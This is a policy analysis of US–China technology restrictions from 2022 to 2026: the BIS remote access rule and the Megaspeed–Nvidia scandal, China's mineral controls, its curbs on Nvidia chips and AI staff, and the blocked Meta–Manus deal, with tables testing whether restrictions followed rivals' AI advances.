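Since October 2022, when Washington stopped Chinese companies from importing the best chips, data centres in Southeast Asia have rented them more and more computing power. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If Chinese companies doubled their computing power at home in 2027, they would have to triple what they rent abroad to reach that third. The projection comes from a think tank that had pressed for tighter controls, and smuggled and rented chips are both hard to count.

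The growth of chip renting explains why officials wanted a rule, but it does less to explain why they issued one in November 2026. BIS had acknowledged the problem by October 2023. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the bill had not become law when BIS acted. BIS used powers it already had, so legal doubt can't fully explain the three-year wait.

| Date | Event |
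|---|---|
| October 2023 | BIS asks for advice on regulating remote access |
| 2024 | BIS begins investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company |
| January 2026 | The House passes the Remote Access Security Act |
| May 2026 | Trump reportedly approves action against suspected chip diversion |
| 16 July 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| August 2026 | Trump reportedly approves action again; the press reports work on a remote access rule |
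| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win control of Congress |
| 5 November 2026 | Trump reportedly approves action a third time |
| 12 November 2026 | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigns |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS releases the rule |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect; Trump meets Xi in Shenzhen |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce puts Megaspeed on the Entity List; Nvidia reinstates Huang |

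### Megaspeed and the split in the cabinet

Megaspeed reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips, and American investigators suspect that it diverted some to China. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month, according to a government statement summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such exports to China, and it maintains that it obeys American export controls.

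The matter became a scandal in November, when Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive became public. Officials already knew she was suspected of working for China, which Beijing denies. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that a classified memo about the relationship had gone to Trump and others in May.

Their six unnamed sources say that Trump then approved action against suspected diversion three times, and that Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, resisted each time. At the last of these discussions, on 5 November, Lutnick reportedly warned that tighter controls "will start a trade war with China". Treasury Secretary Bessent, Secretary of State Rubio, Defense Secretary Hegseth and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, argued for action. The Commerce Department denied that Bessent had confronted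 Lutnick. Most of this account seems to come from people who opposed Lutnick's position.

On 13 November, Bessent said on television that his department and three others had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months but that "Commerce has the pen", according to Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The day before, Reuters had reported that White House officials were discussing whether to remove Lutnick, according to Mollman's *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus* (2026).

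### Why the rule came in November

Officials can't have written the 132-page rule in the four days between Huang's resignation and the rule's release. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had reported by late August that a small group in the administration was working on it. The scandal therefore didn't start the drafting, but it could have determined when the rule came out.

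The argument that a capability gain triggered the rule rests on Kimi K3. The model came out in mid-July, and The Information's report described work done "in recent weeks", so K3 may have prompted the drafting or hurried it. But the House had already voted for a version of the idea six months before K3 came out. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule to the growth of cloud computing and mentions no Chinese model. K3 showed what Chinese developers could do with the computing power they had, and this could have led officials to give higher priority to a gap they already meant to close, much as R1 did for the H20.

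Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, made another claim about Chinese models in the week before the rule, too late to affect the draft. He wrote on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not sell to China. This is one person's research, and Singh's account gives no evidence for it beyond the post. If DePue is right, the developers could have smuggled the chips or rented them abroad. Renting would have been much harder to prosecute, because BIS had long advised that renting computing power was not an export. Morrison Foerster says the new rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of such past rentals.

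Pressure on Lutnick fits the rule's timing best. *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bessent had pushed for months and got his way hours before he and Trump left for Asia, and it calls the rule a policy defeat for Lutnick. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, called it unprecedented for BIS to credit its own rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, also said the controversy over Huang drove the rule. Doshi had no part in the decision, but Trump's earlier approvals support his view, since the administration could have acted in May or August if approval had been enough. By mid-November, Commerce faced public blame from a cabinet colleague and possible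 hearings in a Democratic Congress.

The rule may have come out in November simply because the drafters had finished it. Dated internal drafts would settle this. But officials would not normally release a finished rule as the president set off to meet Xi. In 2023 they had timed their controls to avoid spoiling a summit, and Trump's courtship of Xi had slowed this rule, according to the Los Angeles Times. Asked about the dispute on the day of the release, Trump said one view was that "you don't want to insult China" and the other was to "do what you have to do". He declined to choose between them in public.

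The administration could have issued the rule because of the summit, to have something to trade. American officials said export controls were not up for negotiation, but they might have said so even if the rule was a bargaining chip. Stronger evidence against this explanation is that no public account of the talks mentions an American offer to loosen the rule. It seems that the summit was an obstacle to the rule and that the scandal overcame it.

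Nvidia's position had also weakened. Huang had persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling weaker chips to China was good for American security, according to Caputo and Curi, and he was the industry's most effective opponent of controls. During the decisive week, he was out of his job and under suspicion. Chen and Evers's argument about firms that resist coercion would lead us to expect a restriction when resistance is weakest. A person familiar with BIS's Megaspeed investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened.

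### Beijing's answer

The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" the day after its release, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Both ministries said the rule went against what the two leaders had agreed.

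Chinese officials kept the summit cordial despite the threat. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other leader since taking office. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that Beijing attributed the rule to divisions in Washington and so had a reason to stay close to the president, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. A Shanghai scholar quoted in another Global Times article likewise blamed "departmental power struggles". If China's leaders shared this view, they had less reason to retaliate than if they had seen the rule as Trump's own policy.

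### Southeast Asia and the industry

The week before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The announcement came too early to be a response to the rule, though Malaysia may have expected one. Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator, had asked the administration to coordinate with Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia on possible violations. Under the rule, Commerce will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations.

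Local operators in the five countries have the strongest grounds for complaint. A Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese customers now needs a licence for each purchase of advanced chips, but an American competitor nearby does not. The exemption makes sense if officials trust American companies to check their customers, but it also gives those companies a commercial advantage in a fast-growing market.

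The rule also causes problems further away. It narrows the ways foreign chipmakers can show that an advanced chip isn't a restricted AI processor, and it makes some of those ways depend on the home country of the chip's designer. Holland & Knight warns of immediate disruption for Israeli designers without prior approval. Nothing about these firms had changed, so a rule prompted by a scandal in Singapore also included provisions that officials had prepared for other reasons.

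Chinese developers may look for other hardware. According to Singh, DeepSeek plans to train its next generation, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, with a target date in 2027. Other large Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's software. If DeepSeek succeeds, the limit on renting Nvidia chips will become somewhat less effective. That possibility gave American officials a reason to act before then.

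### Congress and the listing of Megaspeed

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, welcomed the rule and said it closed loopholes that China had exploited "for years". Others in Congress asked why it had taken so long. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused Lutnick of undermining national security by failing to act.

Four days after the summit, Commerce put Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, its first additions since October 2025. The official notice cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but does not say that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia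 scandal* (2026), Republican Senator Pete Ricketts said Commerce still had to explain the delay, and Democrats opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence over the investigation. Nvidia said it had set up a committee to oversee its compliance with export controls.

Chris McGuire, who helped design the 2022 controls, argued that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips, because Commerce had left out a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods and most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that a separate rule already applies American controls to advanced AI chips wherever they are made. On that reading, the listing matters because BIS will now presume that it should refuse Megaspeed a licence, but the listing would still not cover weaker chips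 made abroad.

### After the summit

When Trump met Xi on 19 November, he sat beside Bessent and Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the rule. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese account of the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The two governments pledged more cooperation on AI. In a television interview that week, Trump said the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That would be close to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had abandoned in 2022.

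The rule was still in force at the start of December. The two leaders expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, before their trade truce was due to run out in January. BIS was taking comments on the rule until 19 January, and data centres with large Chinese customers had until mid-February to get their licences.

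## China's restrictions on minerals, chip purchases and AI staff

After the United States restricted remote access to chips in November 2026, the Chinese Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Eight days after the rule's release, the ministry instead made a concession by extending the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). Makers of chips and military equipment need these materials, and China dominates their supply.

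In earlier years Beijing had responded to several American restrictions within days. It has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips and stopped AI founders from leaving the country, but those measures followed different events. No American advance in AI clearly triggered any of these actions.

### What Chinese law allows

China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020. *Charting China's Export Controls*, a January 2025 report from the National Bureau of Asian Research, highlights two of the law's articles. Article 44 extends the law to people and organisations abroad. Article 48 lets China take "reciprocal measures" against a country that abuses export controls and so endangers Chinese security or interests. The law therefore lets China answer a rival's restrictions with its own, although officials decide what counts as abuse and when to respond.

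China was already drafting its export control law by 2018, before the United States blacklisted Huawei in May 2019. In response to the Huawei listing, the Commerce Ministry announced an Unreliable Entity List that same month, which it then used mainly against American arms makers that supply Taiwan and do little business in China. In September 2024 the government also claimed authority over goods with both civilian and military uses that foreign companies make with Chinese technology. The American foreign direct product rule works in much the same way.

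### Seven mineral measures

| Chinese measure | American or allied step shortly before | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, 3 July 2023 | Dutch controls on chipmaking tools, 30 June 2023 | 3 days |
| Licences for more kinds of graphite, 20 October 2023 | Revised US chip rule, 17 October 2023 | 3 days |
| Wider ban on exporting rare-earth technology, December 2023 | None that NBR identifies | – |
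| Licences for antimony, 15 August 2024 | None that NBR identifies | – |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, 3 December 2024 | US controls on memory and chipmaking tools, 2 December 2024 | 1 day |
| Licences for seven rare earths, 4 April 2025 | New US tariffs, 2 April 2025 | 2 days |
| Controls on five more rare earths and on foreign-made goods, 9 October 2025 | US rule on companies owned by listed firms, 29 September 2025 | 10 days |

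Five of the seven measures came within ten days of an American or allied step. That could be a coincidence, because Washington took such steps often. If it took one a month, the ten-day windows would cover about a third of the year, and five or more of seven unrelated measures would fall inside them about 5 percent of the time. At two a month, the chance would be about 57 percent. The dates alone are therefore weak evidence, and the content of the measures is better evidence.

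The gallium and germanium controls came 269 days after the American chip rule of October 2022 but only three days after the Dutch published theirs, according to MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. The ministry said it was not targeting any country and had given advance notice, Xinhua (2023) reported. But Wei Jianguo, a former vice commerce minister, called the controls a "well-thought-out heavy punch" and "just a start", according to Lincoln Daily News' *China's chipmaking export curbs 'just a start', Beijing adviser warns*. Both remarks suggest that officials had prepared the controls before the Dutch announcement. They had time to, since the Dutch had made their intentions public in March.

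Trade records support the view that China restricted gallium and germanium exports in retaliation. By September 2024, Chinese companies had resumed sales of both metals to Germany, Belgium, Japan and Russia, but customs data showed none to the United States or the Netherlands that year. NBR interprets this as a response to the chipmaking controls that Washington, Tokyo and The Hague had coordinated. Japan does not fit this interpretation well, because it restricted the same tools and still received the metals. Chinese industry has little capacity to turn gallium into wafers and relies on Japanese and German firms to do it, which gave Beijing a reason to keep supplying them.

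China's controls on graphite, which battery makers use, came three days after the American rule of October 2023. That timing is consistent with retaliation, and Beijing had more than three days to prepare because American officials had warned it about the rule beforehand. The effect fits retaliation less well. Chinese graphite exports later largely recovered, even to the United States, so if the controls were retaliation, they were mainly a warning.

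The December 2024 ban is the clearest case, because China announced it the day after the American package and singled out the United States. China also barred buyers in other countries from passing the materials on to Americans. According to Caixin Global (2025), this was the first Chinese mineral restriction aimed explicitly at the United States, and it took effect immediately, whereas earlier controls had allowed a month before they applied.

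In April 2025, China imposed controls on seven of the 17 rare earth metals, some of which are used in the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. It did so in response to US tariffs rather than a chip rule, five days before Washington told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 chip.

### The October 2025 controls and their suspension

On 9 October 2025 China added five rare earths to its control list and, for the first time, required licences for some foreign goods that contained Chinese rare earths. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would require a foreign manufacturer to get Chinese approval to export a listed component if certain Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of its value. A $1,000 motor part with $1 worth of those metals in its magnets would meet that threshold.

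The notice also covered the chip industry. Chinese officials would review applications case by case if the items were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for developing AI with potential military uses. The United States had used nearly the same manufacturing limit against China in 2022, and China was now claiming some control over the advanced factories that supply its rivals.

China's Ministry of Commerce gave more than one reason for the controls. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Recent Economic and Trade Policies and Measures*, a spokesperson pointed to the military uses of rare earths and described the controls as a normal refinement of China's export control system. Asked about President Trump's threat to respond with a 100 percent tariff, the spokesperson complained that the United States had taken a string of measures in the 20 days after trade talks in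 Madrid, including the ownership rule of 29 September. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reports that the ministry presented the controls partly as a response to that rule.

Like the American rule, the Chinese notice has an ownership clause, under which officials would in principle refuse exports to subsidiaries in which a listed parent holds 50 percent or more. But the ministry issued six notices that day, with technical lists and the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet, and the ten days after the American rule were very little time to prepare them. Most likely, the package was largely ready, and the American rule led officials to release it when they did and perhaps to add the clause.

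The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December but never took effect, because Trump and Xi agreed a truce on 30 October and China suspended the October package for a year. Two days after that suspension, the ministry paused the December 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, according to GDN Online. Washington also suspended the ownership rule. Because Beijing suspended the October controls so quickly, it probably valued them more for bargaining than for keeping rare earths from foreign armies.

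China's export controls remained stricter than before 2023. The suspension left in place the December 2024 ban on selling dual-use goods to the American military and the general licensing rules for gallium, germanium and antimony. Exporters also still needed licences for the seven rare earths controlled since April 2025, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). American officials complained that Beijing had not kept its side of the truce. Days before the first extension, Treasury Secretary Bessent urged China to carry out its commitments "fully and immediately", according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

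In November 2026 the ministry extended the pause on the October 2025 controls to 10 January 2027 and the pause on the mineral ban to 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the new dates roughly match the end of the tariff deal (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). The two-month extension also maintains the threat, because the controls return unless Beijing acts to stop them. China may therefore still respond to the remote access rule in January, but as of early December it had not answered this major American restriction with a mineral control.

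Some Chinese restrictions stem from disputes that aren't about technology. In January 2026 China banned dual-use exports to the Japanese military. The commerce ministry blamed remarks by Japan's leader that hinted at armed intervention over Taiwan, according to a notice reproduced by the Shenzhen Commerce Bureau.

### Why these minerals

China chose to restrict minerals whose production it dominates, and American restrictions help explain the timing. In 2024 China refined 91 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National. NBR estimates that in 2023 China had about 98 percent of gallium production capacity and 60 percent of germanium capacity.

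NBR tried to predict which minerals Beijing would restrict next. A mineral scores up to 5 points for Chinese dominance of its production and up to 5 for a concentrated American supply. It gains more points if the US government treats it as a priority, and loses up to 5 if Chinese producers depend heavily on exports. Germanium, for example, scores 3 + 1 + 11 − 1 = 14. A draft ranked antimony near the top before China restricted it in August 2024.

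One success is modest support for the method, which NBR says isn't statistically rigorous. Gallium, one of the first two metals China restricted in this series, scores only 9 and ranks near the bottom of the 16 minerals. This seems partly due to an inconsistency, because NBR gives gallium 3 points for dominance, though a 98 percent share should earn 5 under its own rules. Manganese ties for first place, but none of the seven measures covers it. The scores also barely change from month to month, so they can't predict when China will restrict a mineral.

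China's leverage over gallium may not last. CSIS's *Understanding China's Gallium Sanctions* argues that current and potential production in Japan, Germany and Australia weakens the controls. After the controls began, the operator of a Tennessee zinc smelter planned a $150 million plant to recover about 40 tons of gallium and 30 tons of germanium a year. But Chinese companies could flood the market and drive down prices, which makes new production a risky investment. Swings in the Chinese price contributed to closures of gallium production in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan between 2013 and 2016. If China can deter investment this way, it will keep its leverage longer than the location of mineral deposits would imply, and will have less reason to use it soon.

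The December 2023 measure seems meant to protect that chokepoint rather than to retaliate. China had already restricted rare-earth technology, and the measure banned companies from exporting more of the methods for refining the metals and making magnets. Officials had proposed changes to the technology list by February 2023, well before the American rule that autumn. The ban may also hurt Chinese firms. The magnet maker JL Mag had planned a $100 million plant in Mexico, and Japanese competitors hold many of the core magnet patents.

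### Discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips

Beijing can also restrict a rival's sales by telling its own companies not to buy from it. In May 2023 it barred the American memory maker Micron from government procurement after a security review, which many observers took as retaliation for the 2022 chip controls. On 9 December 2024, a week after new American controls on memory and chipmaking tools, it opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli company Mellanox, which China had approved in 2020.

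China's guidance on the H20 and H200, by contrast, came after Washington had loosened its controls. On 31 July 2025, 17 days after Nvidia announced that it would get H20 licences, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged features that could let outsiders track its chips or switch them off. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features. In August officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work. Beijing was again hesitant when Trump allowed H200 sales that December.

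China's guidance against buying Nvidia chips costs Nvidia revenue, but also denies Chinese developers chips they want. The high black-market price of H200 servers in late 2026 suggests that Chinese chips had not filled the gap.

China's stated reason for discouraging chip purchases was security. American legislators had proposed requiring location tracking in exported chips, so the concern had some basis. But Chinese companies kept ordering Nvidia's weaker graphics cards, which would raise the same concern about hidden access. Security may have been one motive, but it does not explain why the pressure fell mainly on AI chips.

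The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese leaders were also motivated by offence at Commerce Secretary Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The offence may have affected the timing, but the policy behind the remark probably mattered more, since its aim of keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia gave Beijing a good reason to refuse the chips.

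Later guidance supports this explanation. The July 2026 instructions allowed some H200 purchases for training but favoured Chinese processors for inference. They were strictest on inference because Chinese chips handle it better than training and so are better substitutes there. Security concerns could also justify this split, since inference handles users' data, but they would not explain why officials allowed some imports into the mainland while most of the chips stayed outside it.

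The guidance also shows why a state and its companies may disagree. In a hypothetical case, a job costs a developer 100 million yuan on imported chips and 150 million on Huawei's. The developer prefers the imports, but the state may think it worth paying the extra 50 million to build up a domestic supplier. If Huawei has no chips left to sell, the job can't be done without imports, and the state gains nothing by refusing them. An exception for training makes sense when Huawei's chips are that scarce. The same reasoning implies that Beijing's restriction on its own buyers would tighten as Huawei's output grows, regardless of what American developers release.

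### Travel limits and the sale of Manus

China's limits on people apply to its own citizens, unlike the American limits on Chinese graduate students. At the end of February 2025, less than six weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal secrets or that American authorities would detain them. In March, The Information reported that DeepSeek was restricting travel by some of its staff. The authorities have not published any such instructions, so their scope is uncertain.

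If the reports are right, the travel limits on DeepSeek's engineers followed a Chinese advance. The engineers were among many competent researchers at a little-known company until it released R1, a model that shook American markets. The limits protected their knowledge of how to build such a model, which they carried in their heads and could easily take abroad.

The best-documented case is that of Manus, a start-up whose AI agent does tasks such as market research and coding on its own. Its Chinese parent, Butterfly Effect, released the agent in March 2025. After the American firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that May, Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. Incorporating there let the company get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).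 Meta announced in late December 2025 that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | Chinese authorities begin reviewing the purchase |
| March 2026 | They stop two co-founders from leaving China |
| 27 April 2026 | The national planning agency prohibits the purchase |
| June 2026 | Meta has cut operational and data ties with Manus |
| 11 August 2026 | Manus announces its return to independence |

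The agency that blocked Meta's purchase of Manus gave no reasons, according to AP's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta said the deal complied with the law. It had also promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. These promises were meant to reassure Washington, but they must have made the sale look worse in Beijing. Business Today's *China blocks Meta Manus deal amid rising scrutiny over AI tech transfers* reports that Chinese critics worried about valuable technology passing to a rival. The government had a legal basis for acting on that concern because it had extended its technology export controls to certain algorithms in 2020.

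Manus did not train a leading model, and its agent ran on other developers' models. By blocking the sale, Beijing was mainly protecting a team, a product and the idea that a Chinese start-up cannot escape Chinese rules by moving to Singapore. A person briefed on the decision told the *Financial Times* that it was meant to stop similar deals and build leverage before a meeting between Xi and Trump, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The timing fits that account, but the review began in January, within weeks of the sale's announcement, so the sale itself triggered it.

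Meta was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google when it bought Manus. American restrictions contributed indirectly to the purchase by giving Manus a reason to leave China, which made it easier for Meta to buy.

China's order to reverse Meta's purchase of Manus was hard to carry out because the sale had closed and Meta had already put Manus's technology into its own products. Lee (2026), in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, reported that data sharing ended in June. By then Meta had had months to learn from Manus's staff. Some users stood to lose data when the companies separated, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). The exit bans will probably deter other founders more than the order will.

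### A proposed method for choosing what to restrict

In March 2026 the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* published a method for deciding which Chinese technologies might need export controls. It ends in a list of 63 technologies, which press headlines called sectors, though most are narrower. They include satellite quantum encryption, electromagnetic catapults, small AI computers that run outside data centres, and "lifelike robots". Xianke Peng, the first author, called the work "only an academic-level exploration" and said the government had not adopted it, according to The Star's *China team drafts 'comprehensive' sanctions list targeting US, allies*.

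The researchers gathered candidates from existing Chinese and foreign technology lists and from patent databases. For advanced materials alone, they used machine learning to group more than 215,000 international patent records and looked for technologies that connect many others. Panels of academics, industry representatives and government-linked specialists then screened the candidates for necessity, feasibility and impact. Necessity is a technology's value to Chinese industry, science or national security. Feasibility depends on how mature the technology is and whether foreign alternatives exist. Impact is the effect a restriction would have on China's own innovation, employment and trade.

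The team drew partly on American practice, and its criteria closely resemble the American ones. Under the American export control statute of 2018, officials are to consider how far other countries have developed an emerging technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. CoCom also considered how well the Soviet Union could already make an item. The Chinese criteria give more explicit weight to industry and jobs. According to the paper, American controls often cover fields where rivals are catching up, whereas the team's search begins with fields where China may already be ahead.

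Patents are an imperfect guide to such a lead. Chinese applicants hold 98 percent of the patents on one method of extracting rare earths, and Chinese factories also dominate the refining. But in 2020, China made 92 percent of the world's neodymium magnets while Japanese companies held the leading patents. A search based only on patents could miss a chokepoint in manufacturing, which is one reason to have experts check the results.

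Beijing proposed its export controls on AI technologies seven months after the paper appeared, but no public evidence links the two. A year before the proposal, no Chinese open-weight model was large enough for its two-trillion-parameter threshold to matter much, so here too a Chinese advance came before the restriction.

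## Do the responses follow a pattern?

China mostly imposed restrictions in response to American measures or attempted purchases, while American restrictions followed a wider mix of events. Comparing the decisions shows how often a restriction came shortly after a rival's gain, and how much that count depends on judgement.

The table covers 19 decisions in which a government or company tightened access, loosened it or left it alone. For each American government decision, it lists as the gain the most recent notable Chinese advance in computing or AI from the cases above, if one came in the previous two years. It lists no gain for decisions by the Chinese government or by companies, because American developers release strong models so often that one would precede almost any date, and neither the Chinese government nor the companies cited one.

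| Decision | Direction | Nearest gain by the rival | Lag | Stated reason | Strongest other cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cuts Soviet access to technology, after December 1979 | Tighter | None | – | Invasion of Afghanistan | Western equipment behind Soviet army trucks |
| No US refusal of supercomputer processors, 2010–2014 | None | Tianhe-1A, November 2010 | – | None published | Policy of easing civilian trade |
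| US refuses processors to supercomputer sites, April 2015 | Tighter | Tianhe-2, June 2013 | 22 months | Work on nuclear explosives | Rivalry in supercomputing |
| US lists Huawei, May 2019 | Tighter | None | – | Breaches of Iran sanctions | Trade talks |
| US cuts Huawei off from foundries, August 2020 | Tighter | None | – | Evasion of US law | Huawei's reliance on TSMC |
| US chip letters and rule, August–October 2022 | Tighter | SMIC's 7-nanometre chip, July 2022 | 1–3 months | Military uses | Nvidia's coming H100 |
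| US revises chip rule, 17 October 2023 | Tighter | Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, 29 August 2023 | 49 days | Near-equivalent chips on sale | Plans reported in June |
| US letters to SMIC's suppliers, late 2023 | Tighter | Mate 60 Pro | 1–4 months | None published | Earlier plan covering an SMIC plant |
| US package on memory and tools, 2 December 2024 | Tighter | Mate 60 Pro | 15 months | Chinese multipatterning | Coming change of president |
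| US requires H20 licences, 9 April 2025 | Tighter | DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | 79 days | Possible use in supercomputers | Tariff war |
| US promises H20 licences, 14 July 2025 | Looser | Kimi K2, 11 July 2025 | 3 days | Deal over magnets | Nvidia's lobbying |
| US announces H200 sales, 8 December 2025 | Looser | DeepSeek V3.2, 1 December 2025 | 7 days | Keeping China on American chips | Nvidia's lobbying |
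| US order on Anthropic's models, 12 June 2026 | Tighter | DeepSeek V3.2 | 193 days | Foreign military intelligence | Amazon's finding |
| No US ban on Chinese models by December 2026 | None | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | – | None published | Trade truce |
| US remote access rule, 16 November 2026 | Tighter | Kimi K3 | 123 days | Growth of cloud computing | Nvidia scandal |
| Chinese rare-earth controls, 9 October 2025 | Tighter | None cited | – | Military uses | US ownership rule |
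| China blocks the sale of Manus, April 2026 | Tighter | None cited | – | None given | The sale itself |
| Anthropic cuts off Windsurf, June 2025 | Tighter | None cited | – | Scarce computing power | OpenAI's planned purchase |
| OpenAI gives notice to Cursor, August 2026 | Tighter | None cited | – | Doubt that SpaceX would keep to terms | Competition with SpaceX |

### Counting from the gains

The US government imposed a new restriction within six months of four of the eight Chinese gains in the table: SMIC's chip, the Mate 60 Pro, R1 and K3. It imposed none that soon after either supercomputer, and it loosened controls within days of K2 and V3.2.

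Counting from the restrictions gives a similar result. Five of the 11 American decisions to tighten restrictions came within six months of a Chinese gain.

Several of these cases are open to dispute, and small changes in the coding move the total a long way:

| Rule for counting | Gains followed by tightening, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| A new American restriction within six months | 4 |
| As above, and the ownership rule of September 2025 counts as following K2 | 5 |
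| As above, with a window of 200 days | 6 |
| Six months, but K3 counts only if Washington banned Chinese models | 3 |
| Six months, and officials approved the restriction after the gain | 3 |
| Six months, and nobody in government had proposed the restriction before the gain | 0 |

The 200-day window adds V3.2, because Commerce sent its order to Anthropic 193 days after that model came out. Nobody has suggested the order had anything to do with DeepSeek.

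The zero in the last row comes from the drafting histories. Biden had approved the 2022 controls before the public knew of SMIC's chip. Officials had planned limits on an SMIC plant before the Mate 60 Pro, had discussed a control on the H20 for more than half a year before R1, and had asked for advice on chip renting almost three years before K3. But ruling out a trigger whenever the proposal came first is probably too strict, because a gain that revives a proposal shelved for years is still a trigger.

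Even four out of eight is weak evidence of a pattern, because Washington has restricted China so often since 2022. Between 1 July 2022 and 16 November 2026, about 60 percent of days fell less than six months before one of the American restrictions in the table. Six of the eight gains came in that period, and four of those six preceded a restriction by less than six months. If the six had fallen on random days, four or more would have done so more than half the time. Six cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but the dates alone don't show one.

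The list of gains is also a biased sample. It includes K2 and V3.2 because they came just before concessions, and the Mate 60 Pro because it alarmed Congress. A fixed rule for choosing gains would add Zhipu's GLM-5.2 from June 2026 and probably several more. The remote access rule would then count as the response to two or three releases, and the success rate would rise without any new American decision.

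The order of the cases may matter more than the total. All three gains between July 2022 and January 2025 preceded a restriction. The two gains in the second half of 2025, when Washington wanted a steady supply of Chinese magnets and minerals, preceded concessions. That would fit a government that reacts to a rival's gains only when the rival can't easily retaliate. But this is a guess from five cases, and the presidency had also changed hands.

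### Which firms BIS put on its list

The Entity List allows a larger test because each entry gives a name and a date. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) counts no more than 25 Chinese additions in any year before 2018 and an average of 140 a year since. The largest totals were 308 in 2024, 204 in 2020 and 183 in 2023. According to the paper, the additions closely follow periods of tension between the U.S. and Chinese governments.

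The peaks match the gains poorly. Neither 2020 nor 2024 contains a gain from the table above, and BIS added no one between October 2025 and November 2026, while Chinese developers released V3.2 and K3. But yearly totals are a rough guide to severity. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) counts only 68 new Chinese entries in 2022, the year of the broad chip rule. The size of a peak also depends on the source, since the same paper counts 148 entries for 2020, well below Albertson and colleagues' 204.

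It is more useful to ask whether BIS picked the firms that were gaining fastest. Hayakawa and Yang come closest to testing how it chose. They estimated which manufacturing and information technology companies traded in Shanghai and Shenzhen were more likely to be added to the list between 2018 and 2022. Their model relates a firm's odds of being added (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) to four traits from the year before: income per worker, physical capital per worker, government subsidies and whether the state owned any shares.

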